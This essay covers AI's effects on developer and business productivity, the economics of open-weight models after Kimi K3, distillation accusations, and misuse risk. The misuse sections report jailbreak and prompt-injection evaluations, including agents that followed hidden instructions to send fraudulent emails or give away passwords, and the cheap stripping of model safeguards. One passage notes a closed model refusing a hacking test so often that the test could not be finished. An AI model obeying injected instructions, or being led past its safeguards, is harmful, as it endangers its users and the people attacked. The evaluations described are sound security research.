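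### More code, but few extra releases

The gains from using AI can shrink a great deal between a single task and a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using their public activity and internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI coding tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been about as active in the same calendar week a year earlier.

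The study covered three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The table shows how activity changed for developers who used all three.

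| Measure | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Releases rose by only 30 percent, probably because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human work, so neither easily replaces the other.

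In a simplified example of this limit, finished software, Y, depends equally on code, C, and human review, H, and all three start at 1. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the formula is Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If AI doubles C and H stays the same, Y rises by 21 percent. Even unlimited code would raise Y by only 26 percent. Doubling both C and H would double Y.

People also have to want what is produced. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no rise in the use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

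The study was not a randomised experiment, and some developers may have adopted AI just as they were starting a large project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI and looking for differences between the groups before adoption. They had no direct measure of software quality, and their data exclude most software that companies write for their own use.

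### A company that doubled its output

Data from the software company with the rapidly growing AI bill help fill that gap. In June 2025 its technology chief asked engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. He and colleagues analysed records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

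AI was probably responsible for only part of the increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes among coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two methods that compared adopters only with coworkers who had not started using AI gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, with wide margins of error. The researchers think these figures are too low, because the methods attribute much of the company's growth in early 2026 to other causes.

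The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code projects begun since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the estimate for older projects was statistically unclear. Hospitals and tax offices that depend on old software might therefore gain less than a start-up would from the same model. The company was also unusually favourable to AI because it did not limit developers' use of the tools.

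The typical pull request became larger, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. People reviewed 68 percent of changes, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but that figure would not include problems that take years to appear.

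*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports the same shortage of reviewers at other companies. In its survey, developers who used AI to review code were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. One company, StrongDM, has told its AI agents that people must not review their code, but most organisations will want someone to check code that handles medical records or tax payments. Wider access to models will help these organisations less if they cannot find reviewers. This fits Ding's theory that the supply of trained engineers limits how fast a technology spreads.

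### Business advice in Kenya

Studies of programmers cover well-paid people whose main task AI does well. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI on a less well-defined task, running a small business in Kenya. They recruited 640 owners of businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls and gave a randomly chosen group free access to an assistant on WhatsApp. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received ordinary business guides, which almost none of them appear to have used.

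Access to the assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit, but the effect differed between stronger and weaker businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version of the study, reports that businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

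Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Owners of weaker businesses more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or spend more on advertising, which can lose money in the wrong situation. Owners of stronger businesses found more specific improvements, such as another power source during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation comes from an exploratory reading of messages and survey answers, so it is less certain than the difference in results between the groups.

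Access alone can therefore widen the gap between businesses. In some narrower jobs, though, AI has reduced the gap between workers. He and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support in which less experienced workers gained most. A support worker can often send the AI's draft almost unchanged, whereas the average owner in Kenya had to choose among nearly two dozen suggestions.

The trial began in 2023 and followed the owners for two months after they got access. Today's models are much better than GPT-4 and might give weaker owners safer advice, but those owners would still have to decide which suggestions suit their business. The typical owner was 26 and had a college degree, so the participants were not among Kenya's poorest people.

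### What a little training can add

A second randomised trial tested whether firms gain from learning where to use AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the Kenyan trial, studied 515 fast-growing start-ups. All received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes the design and comes from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, where Koning co-directs a laboratory.

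The firms that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other firms. They wanted about 40 percent less outside investment, and their demand for workers did not change. Because the firms that saw the case studies were chosen at random, these results are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the developer survey.

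However, most of the extra revenue went to the top tenth of firms. One start-up in the programme went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks, and a few successes like that can raise the average a lot when most firms are new and earn little. The 1.9 figure may therefore overstate the training's effect on a typical firm, and the training may increase inequality between firms.

The trial also does not show the effect of the technical training, because every firm received it. A government choosing between funding cheap access to models and funding courses would need to compare firms that got only access, only training, both or neither. The comparison could include hospitals and older manufacturers, which cannot reorganise as easily as start-ups. In Kenya, the most useful course might have been one on how to judge AI advice, with examples of when a price cut loses money.

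### Gaps between countries and firms

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the use of AI on most days has more than doubled. But average use can rise while gaps in use widen, and adoption figures do not show who earns more as a result.

In Greater China and in the rest of East Asia, 89 percent of developers adding AI to applications used open models, compared with 79 percent worldwide, according to the Mozilla and SlashData survey. In South America and Western Europe, more developers used closed models than open ones.

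| Difficulty with open models | North America | Western Europe and Israel | South Asia | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 26% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 27% | 20% | 39% | 28% |
| Lack of specialised support | 16% | 17% | 31% | 23% |
| No major difficulties | 21% | 9% | 5% | 4% |

Complaints about support vary a lot more between these regions than complaints about the cost of computing, which are about equally common in each. That is another reason to pay for people who can help, especially in South Asia. But Mozilla's survey had only 147 to 286 respondents in each region, all of whom were already building with AI. It missed people who could not afford to start, so it probably understates how much cost matters in poorer countries.

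Eastwood reports that Nagle expects countries with little to spend to turn to open models. Such models can also work where a closed service cannot. For example, farmers in East Africa can diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a phone signal, using a model small enough to run on the phone. Mozilla, which gives this example, does not say whether the farmers' harvests improved.

Income matters much more for heavy use than for occasional questions. A thousand short exchanges with an open model cost a few dollars at most, which many of the Kenyan owners could afford. But about 95 percent of them made less than $340 a month in profit and could not have paid the $856 that the software company spent on Claude Code for each developer. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the same amount of AI work will cost about $66 by April 2027, but richer firms will probably have moved on to better models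 by then.

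## Whether free models weaken investment at the frontier

When users switch to a cheaper open-weight model, a closed developer usually loses the sale. If they switch soon enough after each closed model is released, investors may be reluctant to fund the next frontier model. People argued about this publicly in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and had published its weights by July 28, according to Latent Space (2026). With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who used to build OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that K3 had cut open models' lag behind the best closed models to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimated the lag at four months or more, most likely six.

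### Ball's argument and Stout's reply

In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, Dean Ball called K3 a very good model but argued that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and other long-lived equipment. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, had recently announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was joining the company.

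Three weeks before K3, Ball explained the economics in an essay that Willison quotes. Developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government delays that used up those months, but a free competing model released early would also shorten that period.

Ball also thought that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. While he was in government, he says, self-described "accelerationists" lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would have trained models there with a subsidy and given them away. He did not ask for a ban on open models, and he has often defended them.

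Kristian Stout replied in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), published on Truth on the Market, the blog of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank. He argues that a product can become cheap and interchangeable without the state having to supply it. Linux, a free operating system, does many of the same things as Windows, and private companies built Android phones and much of the cloud-computing business on it. The profits moved to other products and services, such as data, applications and systems integration. Stout adds that Ball cannot claim both that frontier models are far more valuable and that free ones will wipe out the investment behind them, because if customers prefer the free model, the better one was not worth its price.

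Stout is right that free software does not lead to state provision. His second point is weaker, because a model can be very valuable to its users while its developer collects only a small part of that value, which is Arrow's problem again. The price of a free model also leaves out the cost of any frontier research its makers learned from, so we cannot tell from customers' choices alone whether that research was worth doing.

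The comparison with Linux is also limited because thousands of programmers could improve Linux a piece at a time, whereas a frontier model requires a great deal of spending before there is anything to share. Profits that move to other products fund frontier training only if the companies that earn them choose to spend them on it. Google could pay for models out of its cloud and advertising income. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips and depend much more on selling the models themselves, so they have more to lose from free models.

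Lambert accepts Ball's mechanism but welcomes the result. He expects open models to reduce the profit that closed laboratories can reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money, which would slow progress towards the most powerful systems. He thinks this would give society more time to prepare and spread power more widely. Several heads of AI companies also want a slower pace, but by agreement. If falling profits cause the slowdown, companies could cut safety research too.

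### When a developer gets its money back

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month after the cost of serving its users. A free equivalent appears after four months, when the developer has recovered $2 billion. If the model's earnings then fall to $200 million a month, the developer needs five more months to recover the remaining $1 billion, for a total of nine months instead of the six it would have taken without the free model.

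More generally, a model costs C and earns a per month until a free equivalent appears after T months, then b per month. The developer recovers the cost after T + (C − aT)/b months, or before the free model appears if aT is more than C. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Recovered before the free equivalent | Months to recover $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2 billion | 9 |
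| Free equivalent after 3 months | $1.5 billion | 10.5 |
| Free equivalent after 6 months | $3 billion | 6 |
| Later income of $50 million a month | $2 billion | 24 |
| Serving users takes 40% of the stated income | $1.2 billion | 19 |

Whether the free model delays recovery at all therefore depends on whether the gap is three months, the low end of Lambert's range, or Mowshowitz's six. Later income matters even more, and it depends on how many customers stay for reliability, security or convenience and how far the developer has to cut prices to keep them.

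The model also has to sell for long enough to recover its cost. If the developer replaces it after six months, it will have earned 4 × $500 million + 2 × $200 million, or $2.4 billion, which is $600 million less than the $3 billion it cost. But some of that $3 billion probably paid for research that the next model also uses, so charging all of it to one model exaggerates the loss.

Closed competitors also reduce a developer's income, because they release new models every few months. They might have cut the $500 million to $300 million without the free model, in which case the free model costs the developer $100 million a month rather than $300 million. Ball's remark about the first few months applies to all competition, so a government that restricted open models to protect those months would leave much of the competitive pressure in place.

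### Investment and prices since July

Shares in Google fell 4.4 percent, SpaceX 3.1 percent and Nvidia more than 2 percent in a day as news of K3 spread. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that K3 was the cause. The fall in Nvidia's shares is hard to explain economically, since anyone who runs K3 needs a lot of chips. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold them in memory.

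That hardware also limits how cheap a "free" model can be. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output for K3, which Mowshowitz describes as only modestly cheaper than leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, so K3 could not have taken many customers from anyone at first. Other companies could host K3 once the weights were released, but they had to pay for chips too. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, raised its prices in August.

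Investors do not seem to have lost interest in closed developers. Two months after K3, OpenAI was still seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It could hardly have asked for that price if its investors expected free models to ruin it, though it may not get the money. Anthropic's positive cash flow is less informative because it comes from the first half of the year, before K3.

The evidence so far fits Lambert's prediction that the effect would be too weak to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the most valuable companies. It cannot show whether they would have raised or spent more without K3. Answering that would require monthly income figures for individual closed models before and after an open equivalent appeared, and the companies do not publish them.

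### Whether Moonshot copied Claude

On July 22 President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had an internal platform for large-scale training on American models' outputs and kept changing how it accessed those models to avoid detection. He also said the company had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

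Moonshot did not respond to ChinaTechNews's request for comment. One of its employees, Randy Xian, answered on X that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside researchers also complained about the lack of evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had made its own progress, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

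Xian's joke is a good answer to the idea that Moonshot trained all of K3 on Fable's outputs, but it does not rule out a late round of fine-tuning on them or earlier training on outputs from older Claude models. In February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, concludes from such disclosures that engineering alone does not explain Chinese developers' apparent efficiency.

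In September Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days to pass almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude, according to *Kimi Accused of Having Claude Answer for It* (Lin Chengzhi 2026, in Chinese). Moonshot allegedly showed the customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. It declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic sells a competing product, and its own record on using other people's work is mixed. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, Fortune notes.

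K3's behaviour gives some support to the accusation. One tester Mowshowitz quotes found that it called itself Claude about one time in ten, though some of this could have come from Claude's writing on the web. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly helped but was far from the whole explanation. Lambert thinks it contributed little, and Ball himself doubted that it could explain K3's performance.

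The amount matters because a company that learns from a competitor's outputs avoids some of the cost of discovery. Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, says unauthorised distillation shortens competitors' research and lets them charge less. In the $3 billion example, the original developer loses $300 million for each month sooner that copying makes the free equivalent available. If free models depend heavily on distillation, they also could not fully replace the companies they undercut, and they would improve more slowly if those companies invested less. But if Moonshot needs little from Claude, blocking distillation would do little to protect Anthropic's income.

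Stout wants American companies to solve the problem by policing their own services, since they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. This is more precise than banning open weights, and it leaves the cost with the companies that benefit. But it may be difficult. The requests in Anthropic's September case averaged fewer than six per account per day, which would look like ordinary use unless the company could link the accounts.

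US restrictions may soon test how much Chinese AI developers depend on overseas computing and distillation. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that limits on chips and protections against distillation could together push Kimi K4 into 2027. If both restrictions tighten at once, it will be hard to tell which one caused any delay.

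### Who would pay for expensive open models

Developers have paid for most open-weight models themselves. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access after releasing K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let Moonshot reach users through other companies' computers. The publicity from a release also helps. Soon after the launch, Moonshot reportedly told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

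Jamison and Yu (2026), economists at the University of Florida, tried to measure these incentives in *Competing for the Future of AI*. Using data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its costs to the developer. In their account, later gains cover the rest, because a company can learn from people who adapt its model and then build a better one that attracts more users. But they infer the size of those gains by assuming that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness. Their method can't distinguish a company that does so from one that releases weights out of conviction or to please its government.

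Companies that release models openly mainly to catch up may stop once they succeed. Jamison and Yu cite research suggesting that the incentive to release a model may weaken as its quality nears the frontier. Ball thinks Chinese companies publish weights partly because few customers would pay for models that are behind. Mowshowitz believes Alibaba went back to open releases because its closed models could not compete. Supporters of wide access therefore have reason to look for funders whose interest in releasing a model does not weaken as it improves.

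Chip sellers are the most obvious candidates to fund free models. Nvidia already releases open models called Nemotron and helps pay for the Allen Institute for AI's scientific models. If a chip seller keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it would need $5 billion in extra sales to recover the cost of a $3 billion model. It would have little reason to make that model run equally well on a competitor's chips or to reduce the number of chips the model needs.

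A government could pay $3 billion without expecting any sales, but that is far beyond the scale of most public programmes. NAIRR's $30 million for 2026 is one hundredth of that amount. Even the smallest data centre that fits Ball's description, at $10 billion, would cost more than six times what the US government spent on non-defence academic AI research. China's leaders may be more willing to pay. Xi Jinping publicly backed open-source AI in the week of K3's release, and Lambert expects the country to seek wide adoption first and profits later, as it did with cars and solar panels. Publicly funding training would be a much smaller step than nationalising the laboratories, and it would fall well short of Ball's "communism" if private companies hosted the finished model and competed for customers.

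Donors can afford much less. Konwinski's entire $100 million commitment would cover a thirtieth of the $3 billion, but it could pay for many models the size of OLMo 3 and for the datasets and tests that help other developers.

The companies that use AI could also share the cost. Splitting $3 billion equally among the more than 270 signatories of July's open-weights letter would come to about $11 million each, which many of them could easily afford. But a company that paid nothing could download the same weights, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Linux partly avoids this problem because a company that needs an improvement can write it and benefit immediately. A company that paid for a tenth of a training run would get nothing useful unless others paid for the rest.

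A consortium could reward its members with a say in what the model learns, or with several months' use before everyone else. Early access would offer the same temporary lead that a closed developer sells, but the consortium would have promised in advance to publish the weights. The length of that lead would be hard to choose, because few companies would join if it were too short, and other developers might release something better before a long one ended.

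## Misuse when capable models spread

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do little about misuse, whether the funding was public or private. The added harm depends on what criminals could have done without the model. The evidence on this is much better for hacking than for biological weapons.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can monitor users and cut them off, use a second program to look for dangerous requests, fix a weakness for everyone at once, or withdraw the model.

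None of this works on a copy that runs on someone else's machine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer loses these options permanently. People can copy the weights, pass them on and use them where nobody is watching. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can modify the weights that those refusals depend on. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, at a few thousand dollars of computing.

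Many people rent open models from cloud companies instead of running the models themselves, and those companies can monitor their customers. Monitoring may catch careless criminals, but others can run a private copy. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on an eight-chip server like the Brussels hospital's. Renting eight such chips at $1.50 each per hour would cost $12 an hour.

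### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with other tools. A simple estimate multiplies the number of attempts by the added chance of success and by the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, a new model raises their chance of success from 2 to 3 percent, and each success does $1 million of damage. Ten more attempts succeed each year, so the release adds $10 million of damage a year.

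The model might also lead new people to try. If attempts rose to 1,500, then 45 would succeed instead of the original 20, and the release would add $25 million.

The expected harm a release adds depends heavily on what else is available. If criminals could already download an equally good model, a new release would add almost none. If another company were going to publish one in six months anyway, releasing now would add only about $5 million in total. Developers can fairly use this argument to defend a single release, but every developer can use it, and the small increases add up. Five releases that each raised the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points would add $2 million each and $10 million together. A government therefore needs to look at the whole series of releases as well as the latest one.

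Police and insurers have some idea of how often common crimes such as fraud are attempted and how large the losses usually are, but they have almost no past cases of rare disasters to count. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of a deliberately caused pandemic by 1 in 10,000, and such a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm would be $1 billion a year. If the true increase were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be $100 million a year, and if the increase were 1 in 1,000, it would be $10 billion.

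Researchers could not use any record of past events to tell these cases apart. Thirty years without an attack would rule out only a yearly chance above about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Even that assumes conditions stay the same throughout, which they would not if AI were improving. Researchers also cannot run a realistic experiment, so they test pieces of the problem, such as whether a model knows the relevant science and whether it will answer.

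### How far open models trail in hacking

Hacking is easier to study because testers can build computer networks and let models attack them. In its July 2026 study, AISI tested two open-weight Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and compared them with closed models it had tested earlier.

The first part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

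The second part used cyber ranges, simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. One of these, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 tended to stall around step 11. It got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, which was already behind the frontier at its release.

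The four-to-seven-month lag in hacking that Clark cites comes from these results. The older figure of six to ten months comes from AISI's unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. Neither figure measures open models' general abilities. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models across five subjects, including hacking.

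The study has several limits. The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended bank. AISI has only a few such networks, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also did little to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates their ability slightly. It warned that the lag might not apply to the large jump in ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

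Price may matter as much as the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts don't help if the model can never do one of the steps, but lower prices could let a criminal try many more targets, which would raise the first number in the marginal-risk estimate.

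### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Later that month, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a few days before Moonshot released the weights. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

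The two institutes also gave K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. K3 made more progress than GLM-5.2 but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that outcome for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes called the results preliminary because they had run only a few tests. They concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone first gave it access.

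*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security research firm Irregular, describes a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and K3 now has too. Irregular thinks K3 knows enough about security but is less reliable than the best closed models over a long attack.

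Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, seems to have closed more of the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and used the time for safety tests with chosen security partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

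GLM-5.3 is still well behind in long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result so far for an open model. Because of this weakness in long attacks, it is most useful to someone who can plan an attack and wants help with the difficult technical parts.

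### How readily models agree to help

A capable model is less useful to an unskilled criminal if it refuses malicious requests. In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluators sent openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of the requests, and the American models with 8 percent.

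They also tested agents, which are models that can act for a user, by hiding hostile instructions in the material the agents worked with. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions. In the simulation, some sent fraudulent emails or gave away passwords. This endangers the model's users, whereas the first test concerns what users might do to others.

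The evaluators ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights rather than its online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so DeepSeek's own service might have blocked more. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight, so the test did not strictly compare open models with closed ones. Developers can evidently train an open model to resist ordinary jailbreaks, which helps against casual misuse but not against someone who modifies the weights. The agency that ran the test is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

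Newer Chinese models do better on some of these tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when they asked it to develop attacks without stating a bad purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. A criminal has no reason to state a bad purpose, and a security team testing its own software would make much the same request. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this problem when they argue against relying on the model to detect misuse.

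Closed developers can be stricter because they can check who their customers are. SaferAI could not finish its hacking test of Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests but never got past Claude's, though here again Anthropic was testing a competitor.

Other closed models are easier to misuse. According to The Next Web, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. The companies can fix these weaknesses once they know about them, but until they do, a closed model with poor safeguards offers little more protection than an open one.

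Developers of closed models also cannot always tell who is using them. In September 2026, a joint advisory on distillation from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from. The agencies were concerned with Chinese AI companies, but hackers could buy the same service.

### Biological risk

The current evidence on biology comes from tests, not attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. SaferAI also saw no refusals on its biology tasks, which had both harmless and harmful uses.

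CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and someone who cannot recognise a mistake in a detailed answer may waste months on it. However, GLM-5.2 answered 91 percent of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test for PhD-level scientists, where three leading American models scored between 91 and 96 percent. If closed models are safer in biology, this is therefore more likely due to their safeguards than to any large advantage in textbook knowledge.

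Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a multiple-choice test measures none of these. In a better test, some novices would get an open model and others only the internet, and both groups would try a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. The difference in their success rates would estimate how much the model adds to a novice's chance of success, at least for the laboratory work. It would not show how many people want to make such a weapon.

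Because misuse of AI in biology could do so much damage, governments may reasonably act on weaker evidence about it than they would require for fraud. For the same reason, they could concentrate on the few AI skills that could do the most harm. A public programme could pay for open models that translate text or write software, while withholding the weights of models that give real help with dangerous biology.

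### The attacks on South Korean banks

The clearest recent case of harm is a series of break-ins at several South Korean banks, reported on September 30, 2026, and apparently carried out with AI agents. They were the first known attacks of this kind on the financial sector, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The attacks affected at least seven institutions and 68,000 people, according to early reports. By mid-October, regulators had raised the count to 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The stolen data included names, contact details and national identity numbers.

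The attacker used both open and closed models. The American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to ARTEX, an autonomous hacking tool from China, and to two open-weights models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and a closed one, Grok 4.6, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The attacker also worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and signed the open-weights letter in July, so it has an interest both in stressing the threat and in defending open models.

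This case shows that criminals now use the kind of model that AISI tests, and within weeks of its release. The effect of the open weights is much less clear. If the attacker reached GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service, Z.ai could have monitored the requests, and releasing the weights made no difference to that part of the attack. Without either open model, the attacker might have done more of the work with Grok.

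The banks' defences matter too. By October 8 South Korean regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. A skilled person could perhaps have broken into some of the 16 firms without AI, though probably not so many so quickly. President Lee Jae Myung thinks AI now lets people without special skills hack easily. If so, the number of attempts may grow faster than their success rate.

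Counts of known incidents can also mislead when used to compare open and closed models. The developer of a closed model can find misuse in its own records and report it, but investigators can find misuse of a privately run copy of an open model only through evidence from the attacker or the victim. Closed models could therefore appear in more reports even if criminals used open ones more.

### What Washington considered and dropped

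American officials had discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models well before these attacks. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The White House considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans.

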